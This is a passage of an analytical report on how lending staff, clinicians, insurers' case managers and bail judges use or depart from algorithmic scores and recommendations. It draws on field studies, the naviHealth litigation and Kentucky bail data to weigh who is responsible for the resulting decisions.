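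The hard limit still stopped most of the applications that failed at first, with about 84 per cent also failing on the last trial. The other 16 per cent, roughly 5,600 applications, eventually met the cut-off, though not all became loans because customers could turn down the offer. The bank prohibited overrides, so it would have reported an override rate of zero while reversing as many as one rejection in six.

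### Correction or manipulation

Entering new data can be honest, debatable or dishonest, and the final file looks the same in all three cases. The caterer's officer might notice that he typed her yearly van insurance as a monthly cost, which he ought to fix. He might count her new school contract as income although the school hasn't paid her yet, which is debatable. Or he might lie by leaving out one of her debts.

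Berg and colleagues used later defaults to tell honest corrections from manipulation. If officers were mostly correcting mistakes, a loan that needed many trials should be no riskier than another loan with the same final rating. After the change, 3.67 per cent of loans with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 2.28 per cent of the rest. The gap was significant only in the rating class at the cut-off. In that class, 12.15 per cent of loans with more than two trials defaulted before the change, compared with 7.09 per cent of the others. After the change, the figures were 10.11 and 7.83 per cent. These comparisons may understate the problem, because an officer who succeeded with a single false entry needed only two trials, so that loan is counted among the others.

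Other details also suggest manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when officers left less time between trials, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers need a document to support a higher income, but they can lower debts just by leaving one out. The strongest sign is that the first rating predicted defaults but the improvement from first to last trial did not, so the new figures apparently added no accurate information about the borrowers.

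A few of these officers probably recognized sound applicants and adjusted the inputs to get them past a rigid algorithm. If that had been common, though, the improved ratings should have helped predict who would repay.

The 2013 working paper studies one bank during a financial crisis. In the later journal article, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report that manipulation was widespread among officers and that weak performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Neither version compares the bank with one that allowed overrides, so we can't tell how much of the manipulation came from the ban and how much from the bonus. Officers with a quota of overrides might have used it up first and then manipulated the figures.

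### Who approved the loan?

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. A manager who opened the file from 4 May 2009 would have seen a customer with €10,000 of debt, a rating of 11 and a loan the rules allowed. If the customer had defaulted, the manager might have blamed bad luck or the scoring model. The officer could have said the computer approved the loan, and the file would have supported this.

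But the officer had both control and knowledge, the two usual conditions for responsibility, because he or she saw the results of other figures and then chose the one that produced the approval. An officer who openly overrides a score has no more control, but at least leaves a name and perhaps a reason that somebody can question.

Measures that compare final decisions with recommendations can't detect this kind of influence. On Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility, an officer who always follows the last recommendation scores 0, even if he typed in whatever was needed to get it. European law has begun to cover steps before the final decision. The EU's highest court has ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, though a score that an officer has adjusted isn't the work of the machine alone.

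The bank also bears a good deal of the responsibility. It paid officers for volume, didn't change their targets when it tightened the cut-off, and checked only a random sample of documents. One of its risk-management systems had stored every trial, but most officers didn't know this, and the risk department had rarely looked at the data. The bank could have checked, at little cost, for officers who kept lowering customers' recorded debts until the rating passed.

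The possibility of manipulation also weakens the honest officer's excuse that he had no choice, if typing in a false figure counts as a way to get the caterer her loan. Taken literally, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame formula would count the lie as an available alternative and assign him some blame for not telling it, though less because he would risk dismissal. That would be wrong, because nobody can fairly demand that he deceive his employer. The formula should compare refusing the loan only with things he was permitted to do, such as checking her figures for real mistakes. An officer who accepts a rejection without checking the figures has a weaker excuse than one who has made sure they are right.

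A bank can make the hidden decisions visible by keeping every trial and asking for a reason whenever someone changes a figure after a rejection. It can also have one person enter the data and another decide. Staff may then use their discretion at a different step. *Out of Balance?* (2025), a conference abstract based on 20,734 loan applications, describes a lender whose rules used an algorithm's risk score to recommend either a video or a face-to-face interview. More experienced evaluators followed these recommendations less. The type of interview could affect what an evaluator learns about the caterer, even though choosing it is not a credit decision.

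### When the lender knows something the model doesn't

The officers at the European bank used their hidden discretion badly, but they had a bonus to earn and nobody was monitoring them. Open discretion might work better. Three recent field studies compare lending with more and less discretion, or with and without human judgement. They measure repayment, errors and profits, but not how responsible officers felt or whom people blamed. Their results still bear on responsibility, because an officer's failure to override matters more if overriding would probably have prevented a harm, and a bank's ban on overrides is harder to defend if the bank could have known what it would lose.

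*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on discretion with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies all used Credit2B, a platform that predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. Half of them received a new slider, set to the recommended limit, with an instruction to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The others saw only the recommendation.

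The companies without a slider could still lend more or less than the platform recommended, so the slider only made departures easier. The gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18 per cent more in the slider group than in the other group. Companies with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more in total, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts.

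Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than in the control group. All the improvement came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. The lenders' private knowledge seems to have helped only where the machine had very little information.

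If the caterer posts photographs of her wedding buffets, she would belong to the group in which discretion made no difference. But that result is an average over many firms, and her photographs don't show that a client went bankrupt owing her money. The result still suggests that a bank loses little by restricting officers who have no specific facts to add, and that a ban without exceptions is hardest to justify for applicants the model has little data on.

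Discretion had a different effect when several lenders were competing for the same customer. In those cases, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks than companies without it, but their future sales orders grew more. They may have accepted some late payments to keep a customer. The model predicted only late payment, so decisions that counted as mistakes by that measure may not have been mistakes given the companies' own goals. Someone may therefore override a model because they have a different goal, even if they agree with its prediction, and that goal ought to be in the written reason.

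The experiment was brief and concerned trade credit, which is usually short-term and carries no explicit interest. Costello also sits on the platform's advisory board, although random assignment makes it harder for a researcher's bias to affect the result.

### Disagreeing at the right time

Even an officer with useful knowledge has to recognise when it should change the decision. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this problem, in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together under four conditions. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone.

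ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Lu, says in its introduction that the evaluators were "encouraged" to assess the recommendations critically. This is a little misleading, because the four conditions differed in what evaluators could see, not in whether anyone urged them to disagree. Evaluators who saw the rationale did not disagree much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree.

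According to Lu, the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They did this best when its output seemed contradictory. For example, an officer might notice that the screen lists a steady income among the caterer's strengths and an unstable income among the reasons to refuse her. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

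The corrections mainly helped people like the caterer. They reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. But the interview and the paper's abstract give only the directions of these effects, so a bank could not use them to estimate how many wrongful rejections it would avoid.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report similar results from a field experiment at a major Asian microloan company. Evaluators did best when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias. The two papers share two researchers and have much the same design, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

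Explanations also affect what we can expect of an officer. If his screen shows "late payments" and not just "decline", he has both the objection and the bankruptcy notice that answers it, so it is much harder for him to say that he couldn't have known.

Lu told ASU News that accountability rests with "the entire decision-making system" and not just with the algorithm. This is a sensible warning against testing only the model, but it would be useless to the caterer, because a system can't explain itself to her or face consequences, and each person in it could blame the others. Lu also recommends that banks define who has authority to decide and when they may override the algorithm, which would give her someone to ask about the decision.

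### Officers who can change everything

Loan officers at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province have very wide discretion. The company relied on human experts until 2020, then let an AI system decide alone, and brought loan officers back in mid-2023. One reason for their return was a new limit on interest rates, which kept the company from covering the risk of doubtful borrowers by charging them more.

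*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company makes lending decisions. A customer officer helps the applicant with the forms and collects her information. The AI system adds more than 20,000 variables from other sources and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the case to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer makes the final decision on all four points and has to write down the reasons, whether or not the decision follows the recommendation.

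Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.58 | 24.62 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers lent more money for longer at lower rates, and the company earned about 9 per cent more per loan than it would have by following the AI. The average gain per loan was only 0.209 per cent of the amount lent. The officers' decisions reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of the loans, so this small average combines many departures from the AI that raised profit with many that lowered it.

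The AI's profit is an estimate, because nobody lent on its terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms, and that a smaller credit limit would have proportionally reduced the amount they drew. If larger loans make default more likely, the first assumption makes the officers look better than they should. The results held when the researchers looked only at loans with little risk of default, and few borrowers overall failed to repay the principal. One reason is that the company's collectors may contact a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame her into paying. A larger loan can therefore benefit the lender even when it harms the borrower.

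The study also leaves out all applicants the company refused, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping their data. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their comparison, since the company told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI would approve. The AI would therefore have refused almost all of these applicants too, so the officers' decisions didn't change the outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring profit, but without their data nobody can check whether the officer and the AI were both wrong to turn someone down.

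Officers contributed more when their notes mentioned facts that are hard to put in a database, such as support from a borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. These facts were associated with an improvement of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the amount lent. The caterer's bankruptcy notice is this kind of information. Officers contributed less, by about 0.6 to 1 percentage point, when they came from the borrower's home town, had fewer approvals than their colleagues, or dealt with a customer officer in a remote area. The result for remote areas resembles what happened at the European bank. The Chinese company has separated data entry from the decision, but the people who collect the data may still misrepresent it, and distance makes them harder to supervise.

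Officers also did worse at busy times and when they seemed to distrust the algorithm. The study treated requests for figures the AI had already processed as one sign of distrust, but an officer might make such a request out of stubbornness or to check for mistakes. All these results are correlations, so they can't show that any one habit caused the gain or loss.

In July 2024, the company began explicitly considering loan quality, including defaults, when evaluating its officers. Afterwards, personal ties and pressure to approve loans hurt profits less, and the facts in officers' notes became more valuable. But fatigue and apparent distrust of the algorithm hurt profits more. Officers who have to answer for bad loans may trust their own judgement more, even when they are tired or wrong. They still had little reason to worry about wrongly refusing applicants, since the company keeps no records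 of the people it rejects.

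## Clinical care: when departing is allowed but penalised

When the Chinese lender began to judge its loan officers partly by defaults, the officers kept all their powers but used them differently. Employers can influence clinicians in the same way. The rules usually allow doctors and nurses to depart from a recommendation, but their freedom in practice depends on how much trouble a departure causes them.

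Prescribing software can block an order until the doctor does extra work. A risk score can trigger a protocol, such as blood tests and antibiotics for suspected sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which staff have to stop if they disagree. Clinicians may need a colleague to sign off on departing from a recommendation. An employer can set a target that leaves little room for departures and question staff who miss it. Even clinicians whose employer does none of this may worry about how an override would look in court.

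Medical writers use "hard" more loosely than this report does. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count an alert as a hard stop if it either prevents an action altogether or requires a third party to override it. The second kind is a form of supervisor approval, which this report classes as a soft limit.

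For nurses, the third party would often be a doctor. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off because a patient's pulse is fast, but her nurse knows the patient has just climbed two flights of stairs with the physiotherapist. If only a doctor can cancel the protocol and the doctor is in surgery, the nurse has to either start treatment she believes is pointless or leave the protocol unfinished under her own name. A similar problem arises if a staffing score allots a ward four nurses, the senior nurse thinks it needs five, and only a manager can approve the fifth. In both cases, the person who knows most about the patients can't make the decision. We can blame the nurse for not calling the doctor, but not for how long the doctor takes to answer.

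### A drug alert that worked too well

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. But doctors see so many warnings about drug combinations that they tend to ignore them, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a trial of an alert that Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop". If a clinician ordered one of two drugs for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist.

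The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 per cent of alerts in the blocking group and 13.5 per cent in the other group.

The inconvenience was probably essential. In a separate trial, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a milder alert against prescribing warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers (*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*). Clinicians had to respond to the alert, but it did not reduce how often they prescribed the drugs together compared with an ordinary warning. The two trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so they don't show exactly how much inconvenience is enough.

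The university's review board ended the blocking trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". He may have meant the delays themselves.

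The researchers counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on prescribing the second drug, even if the patient needed both. Strom estimated that about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. The researchers also judged success by prescribing, not bleeding, so the number of bleeds the alert prevented is unknown and can't be weighed against the four delays.

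### Blame for a delay

Suppose a doctor knows that her patient needs both drugs, and the alert blocks her order. If she gives up, she is to blame for the delay, because certifying the need would have been a nuisance but no real sacrifice. If she certifies it and the order then sits in a queue overnight, the delay is mostly the hospital's fault, although she may have had reason to check that the drug arrived. The case is harder if she wrongly believes that the block is final, because she had control over whether the patient got the drug but didn't know it. Whether she should have known depends largely on how well the hospital explained the alert.

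Clinicians in the trial had no say over how the alert worked or how awkward it was to certify a need. Each saw only their own patients, so they could not easily notice that the alert was delaying treatment across two hospitals. The researchers and the review board could see the delays and acted on them. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the blocking alert would so obviously work that leaving half the clinicians with the usual procedure would be unethical. A hospital that had installed the alert on that assumption might never have counted the delays, and each one would have looked like a single doctor's mistake.

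A later trial suggests how often a blocking alert might stop a correct order. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot in 2022 and 2023 of alerts that appeared when a prescription for either of two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, departed from the package instructions. Of 243 alerts, 16 (6.6 per cent) were false because the patient's electronic record was incomplete. The researchers also found two situations in which they had designed or set up the alerts incorrectly, and they quickly fixed both.

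These alerts apparently did not block orders, so a doctor who knew what was missing from the record could still place the order. If they had, 16 prescriptions would have been delayed because of gaps in the data, and the doctors would have had to explain the delays to their patients.

### A target of one per cent

A target can put pressure on every decision in a clinician's caseload, while a blocking alert makes a single order harder to place. The best-known example of such a target comes from naviHealth, a company that manages post-hospital care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

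NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients in a database to predict how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager collects the patient's records, runs the tool, and recommends either more care or an end to payment. One of the company's physicians makes the final decision.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. They obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep patients' total time in nursing homes within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for up to 101 days between them.

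This leaves very little room for a patient who is sicker than the algorithm predicts. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days, whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days past the predicted discharge. If one of the ten patients stayed those extra 16 days, the other nine would have to leave a combined 15 days early for the case manager to meet the target.

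The 2023 target also included "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or soon have to return to hospital. So a patient who got worse and went back to hospital could apparently offset someone else's extra days.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not a patient was entitled to the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it isn't clear that she lost her job for departing from the algorithm.

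Training documents prepared case managers for arguments with nursing homes. If a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager could reply that the prediction came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the algorithm's estimate stands unless someone can show that the patient is an exception. NaviHealth said this guidance was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

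UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. naviHealth did not dispute that the 1 per cent target existed, but said it relied on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. It said supervisors would look into why an employee missed the target, but would not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee by it alone.

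Unlike a loan officer with only one option, the case managers could recommend a longer stay whenever they thought a patient needed it. But a target works much like a cap when employees can be dismissed for missing it.

### Knowledge on one desk, control on another

UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians, not the tool, decide to end payment. That could be true even if everything the former employees said about the target is true, because the target applied to the case managers, who prepared the records and made the recommendations that physicians relied on.

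In 2021, naviHealth staff in at least two states complained that physicians were overturning their recommendations for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. In internal messages that Ross and Herman reviewed, a supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

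If the supervisor was right about that physician, the two usual conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, were split between two people. The case manager knew about the antibiotics but couldn't extend the stay, and the physician could extend it but may not have known about them. This doesn't create a responsibility gap, because the physician had the file and a duty to read it, but both of them could still offer an angry family an excuse.

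Lynch correctly told families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision, but some screamed at her anyway. Another former employee, who reviewed patients' charts, described feeling like part of a gear that was "grinding out savings".

These accounts do not fit easily with the drone experiment, in which people with no real choice felt less responsible. The naviHealth staff could depart from the algorithm's recommendations, though they risked being penalised for it, and some felt guilty about the choices they made. The interviews are rare and useful evidence on soft limits, but the reporters spoke to only a handful of people, most of them unhappy former employees, and staff who felt no guilt would have had less reason to contact a journalist.

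### The case against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

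The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, they claim that the company told employees to follow the predictions strictly and disciplined those who did not. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that the company expects nobody to hold it accountable for wrongful denials.

According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company says that the tool is only a guide for families and care providers, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the suit "has no merit".

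The often-repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90 per cent error rate is the plaintiffs' inference from appeals. They say that patients appeal only about 0.2 per cent of denials and win about 90 per cent of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we couldn't tell from those how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower. But 18 reversals out of 20 would be a bad result for any review process, and some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill or confused to appeal.

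| Claim | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| NaviHealth had a 1 per cent target in 2023 | In internal documents; the company doesn't deny it |
| Staff who missed the target risked discipline | Former employees' accounts and the plaintiffs' allegation; the company denies judging anyone by this measure alone |
| The tool decided who lost coverage | Alleged and denied; the court has not ruled on it |
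| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019 | A finding of a 2024 Senate staff report, which the court cited |
| The tool is wrong 90 per cent of the time | The plaintiffs' inference from appealed denials |

Judges have found some individual denials wrong. Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. NaviHealth's algorithm predicted she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer, a different company that had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. In a UnitedHealthcare case, the tool predicted 15 days for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, and payment ended shortly afterwards. A judge ordered full payment for her stay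 of almost three months. These rulings establish that the patients needed more care, but not whether a physician or the algorithm actually made the decision to stop paying.

In the Minnesota case, the trial judge ruled that federal law overrides several of the claims and dismissed them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the members say the company broke this promise. If a physician signed whatever the algorithm predicted, the court may have to decide whether signing counts as making the decision.

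In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to supplant physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about such care. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code. The court treated the pressure on staff as more relevant than the code, which makes sense if the dispute is about who decided. The court expressly did not decide whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

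In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs seek damages by arguing that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had paid for. On this theory, the company could owe a member money even if the algorithm's prediction was right, because the loss is the missing human judgement. The plaintiffs also propose an alternative measure of damages based on the breaches of contract.

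In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may change. On 1 September, Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and required both sides to propose other extensions. The new defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

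### Defensive following

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Similarly, clinicians practise *defensive following* when they accept a recommendation because it is the safest course for themselves, although they believe another course would be better for the patient.

Suppose an alert recommends a strong antibiotic for a man with weak kidneys. After examining him, his doctor thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that he has the infection it treats. The drug would do him 10 units of harm if he doesn't need it, and a missed infection would do him 40. If the doctor gives him the drug needlessly, she will face a few questions, which would do her 1 unit of harm. If she overrides the alert and he turns out to be infected, the record will show that she ignored a correct alert, which would do her 50.

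| Doctor's choice | Chance that it is wrong | Expected harm to patient | Expected cost to doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the alert | 90% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Override the alert | 10% | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |

Overriding the alert is better for the patient but much riskier for the doctor. With these numbers, the patient is better off without the drug whenever the chance of infection is below 20 per cent. A doctor who thought only of herself would override the alert only if the chance were below about 2 per cent. If it were between 2 and 20 per cent, she would give him a drug that she expected to do more harm than good.

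Her fear of being wrong alone has some basis, since mock jurors in some studies judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice than for accepting it. The hospital could reduce the problem by reviewing needless treatment as carefully as missed infections, or by protecting doctors who record a good reason for an override. In this example, it would have to cut her penalty for a wrong override from 50 to below 9 for the two columns to agree.

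Penalties can also protect patients from overconfident doctors. If the real chance of infection is 30 per cent, the expected harm is 7 with the drug and 12 without it, so the man is better off if fear of a lawsuit leads his doctor to give the drug. The case for penalising overrides therefore depends on whether clinicians tend to be right when they disagree with the algorithm. A hospital can check this only if it follows up on overrides that turned out well.

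Defensive medicine usually means too much care, because doctors fear being sued for something they failed to do. If naviHealth's former employees are right, it was safer for case managers there to recommend less care, because they had more to fear from supervisors who tracked their numbers than from patients' lawyers. Whether clinicians protect themselves by erring toward too much care or too little seems to depend on who can punish them.

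### Liability without control

Clinicians have reason to worry that they will be held liable for systems they neither chose nor designed. A patient who waits three days for an antibiotic can easily name the doctor in a complaint, but is unlikely to learn who decided how the alert should work. UnitedHealth's defence in the Minnesota case creates a related risk. Insisting that its physicians made the decisions strengthens the company's answer to the contract claims, but it also identifies those physicians as the people who cut off care. The plaintiffs have sued the companies and fifty unnamed defendants, so the physicians may never face a claim. In a different case, the same argument could make them a moral crumple zone.

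A counterargument is that professionals are supposed to refuse bad advice, whether it comes from a colleague, a manager or a machine. Prashant Vaishnava, a physician and former medical director at another firm that manages care for insurers, told Ross and Herman that a reviewer is "responsible for all of the information that's in front of them", whether the file has two pages or 300. Patients can't check a physician's reasoning, so they rely on the signature as evidence that somebody has checked it.

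This is convincing for a reviewer who has the power to extend a patient's stay and enough time to read the file. It is less convincing for a case manager. One case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

The formula for degrees of blame gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a patient should clearly stay, and N is again 10. The reviewer is certain to prevent the wrongful denial if he reads the file and approves the stay, which has a cost of 2 in the formula, so his blame for denying it is 1.0 × 8/10 = 0.80. The case manager can request an extension, but only a quarter of requests succeed, and asking puts her job at risk, so the cost is 6. Her blame for not asking is 0.25 × 4/10 = 0.10. If the company gave the reviewer so many files that reading one properly meant missing his own targets, his blame would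 fall too, and the company's excuse that a physician had decided would be weaker.

The case manager can also tell the patient how to appeal and that appeals often succeed. Even if an ordinary patient's chance of winning were only half what the plaintiffs report, this would help more than a request to a reviewer who usually refuses. But former case managers told Ross and Herman that when patients appealed, which typically added several days to a stay, supervisors wanted to know what had gone wrong.

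## Bail and sentencing: when a recommendation gives judges cover

NaviHealth's case managers feared supervisors who tracked their numbers. American judges are far more independent, but many must win elections, and voters rarely hear about a judge's decisions until someone the judge released commits a crime. Many courts now give judges a risk score or a recommendation before they decide, and almost always let them depart from it. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if the decision goes wrong. This *cover* could change judges' decisions even when the recommendation gives them no new information.

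Unlike at sentencing, the defendant at a bail hearing is still legally innocent, and the judge decides whether he can wait for his trial at home and on what conditions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how police in Kentucky arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. By law, bail judges should set the mildest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, so the decision is mostly a prediction.

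At sentencing, a judge may still want to know how likely the offender is to commit another crime, but also has to consider how much punishment the offender deserves and whether he could reform. A risk score covers most of what matters at bail but only part of what matters at sentencing, so a sentencing judge may have a good reason, unrelated to risk, to depart from it.

### Kentucky's recommendation

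From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge could learn the risk level but not the points, and made the bail decision within a few minutes.

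A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation was *presumptive*, meaning it stood unless the judge gave a reason for departing from it. This was a very soft limit, because the judge only had to say something like "flight risk" to the officer on the phone.

The law's recommendation was much more lenient than judges' existing practice. Just before it took effect, about 90 per cent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off at 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature set it at 14. The legislature could have used the same predictions to support a much stricter recommendation or a more generous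 one.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which changed the judges' decisions. In Kentucky, judges already had the scores when a law added recommendations. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from before and after that law, leaving out offences for which it also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

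She first compared defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, who got no recommendation before or after the law. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise in the second. Even after this increase, judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

Albright then compared defendants just below the cut-off, with 13 points, to those just above it, with 14. After the law, the lower-scoring group was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Besides having different recommendations, the lower-scoring group was described to judges as "moderate" and the other as "high", and the higher-scoring group more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both of these other differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points, so she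 subtracted the old gap from the new one.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have changed their decisions because they were hearing the levels for the first time. To check this, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap in lenient bail between the two groups was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. The ratio of these gaps suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, so newly heard levels could explain only a little of the change.

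| Step in the calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gap in lenient bail at the moderate–high cut-off after the law | 12.7 |
| The same gap before the law | 6.5 |
| Difference | 6.2 |
| Most that newly heard risk levels could explain | 1.6 |
| Effect of the recommendation alone | 4.6 to 6.2 |

Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate for borderline cases by about 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the figure at 50 per cent. The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so the pre-law gaps are imprecise. It also assumes that judges paid equal attention to the risk levels at both cut-offs.

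A simpler check supports the idea that recommendations give judges cover. Albright looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges don't need a score to see that these defendants are low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

### A cheaper mistake

Albright attributes the change to the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. As in lending, people can see when a lenient decision was a mistake, but not when a harsh one was.

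Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or committing a crime if she releases him, and the blame would do her 50 units of harm. The expected harm to her from releasing him is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If she sets money bail, there is a 60 per cent chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, which would do her 10 units of harm (through complaints about crowded jails, say). The expected harm from setting bail is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is lower, so she sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. Her estimate of his risk stays the same, but she expects to take only half the blame if it goes wrong. The expected harm from releasing him falls to 0.2 × 25 = 5, so she lets him go.

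Albright told McKay that after the law, some of the blame for a lenient decision may go to the legislature. Albright also cites a news report that during attempts to reform bail in New York, judges there routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

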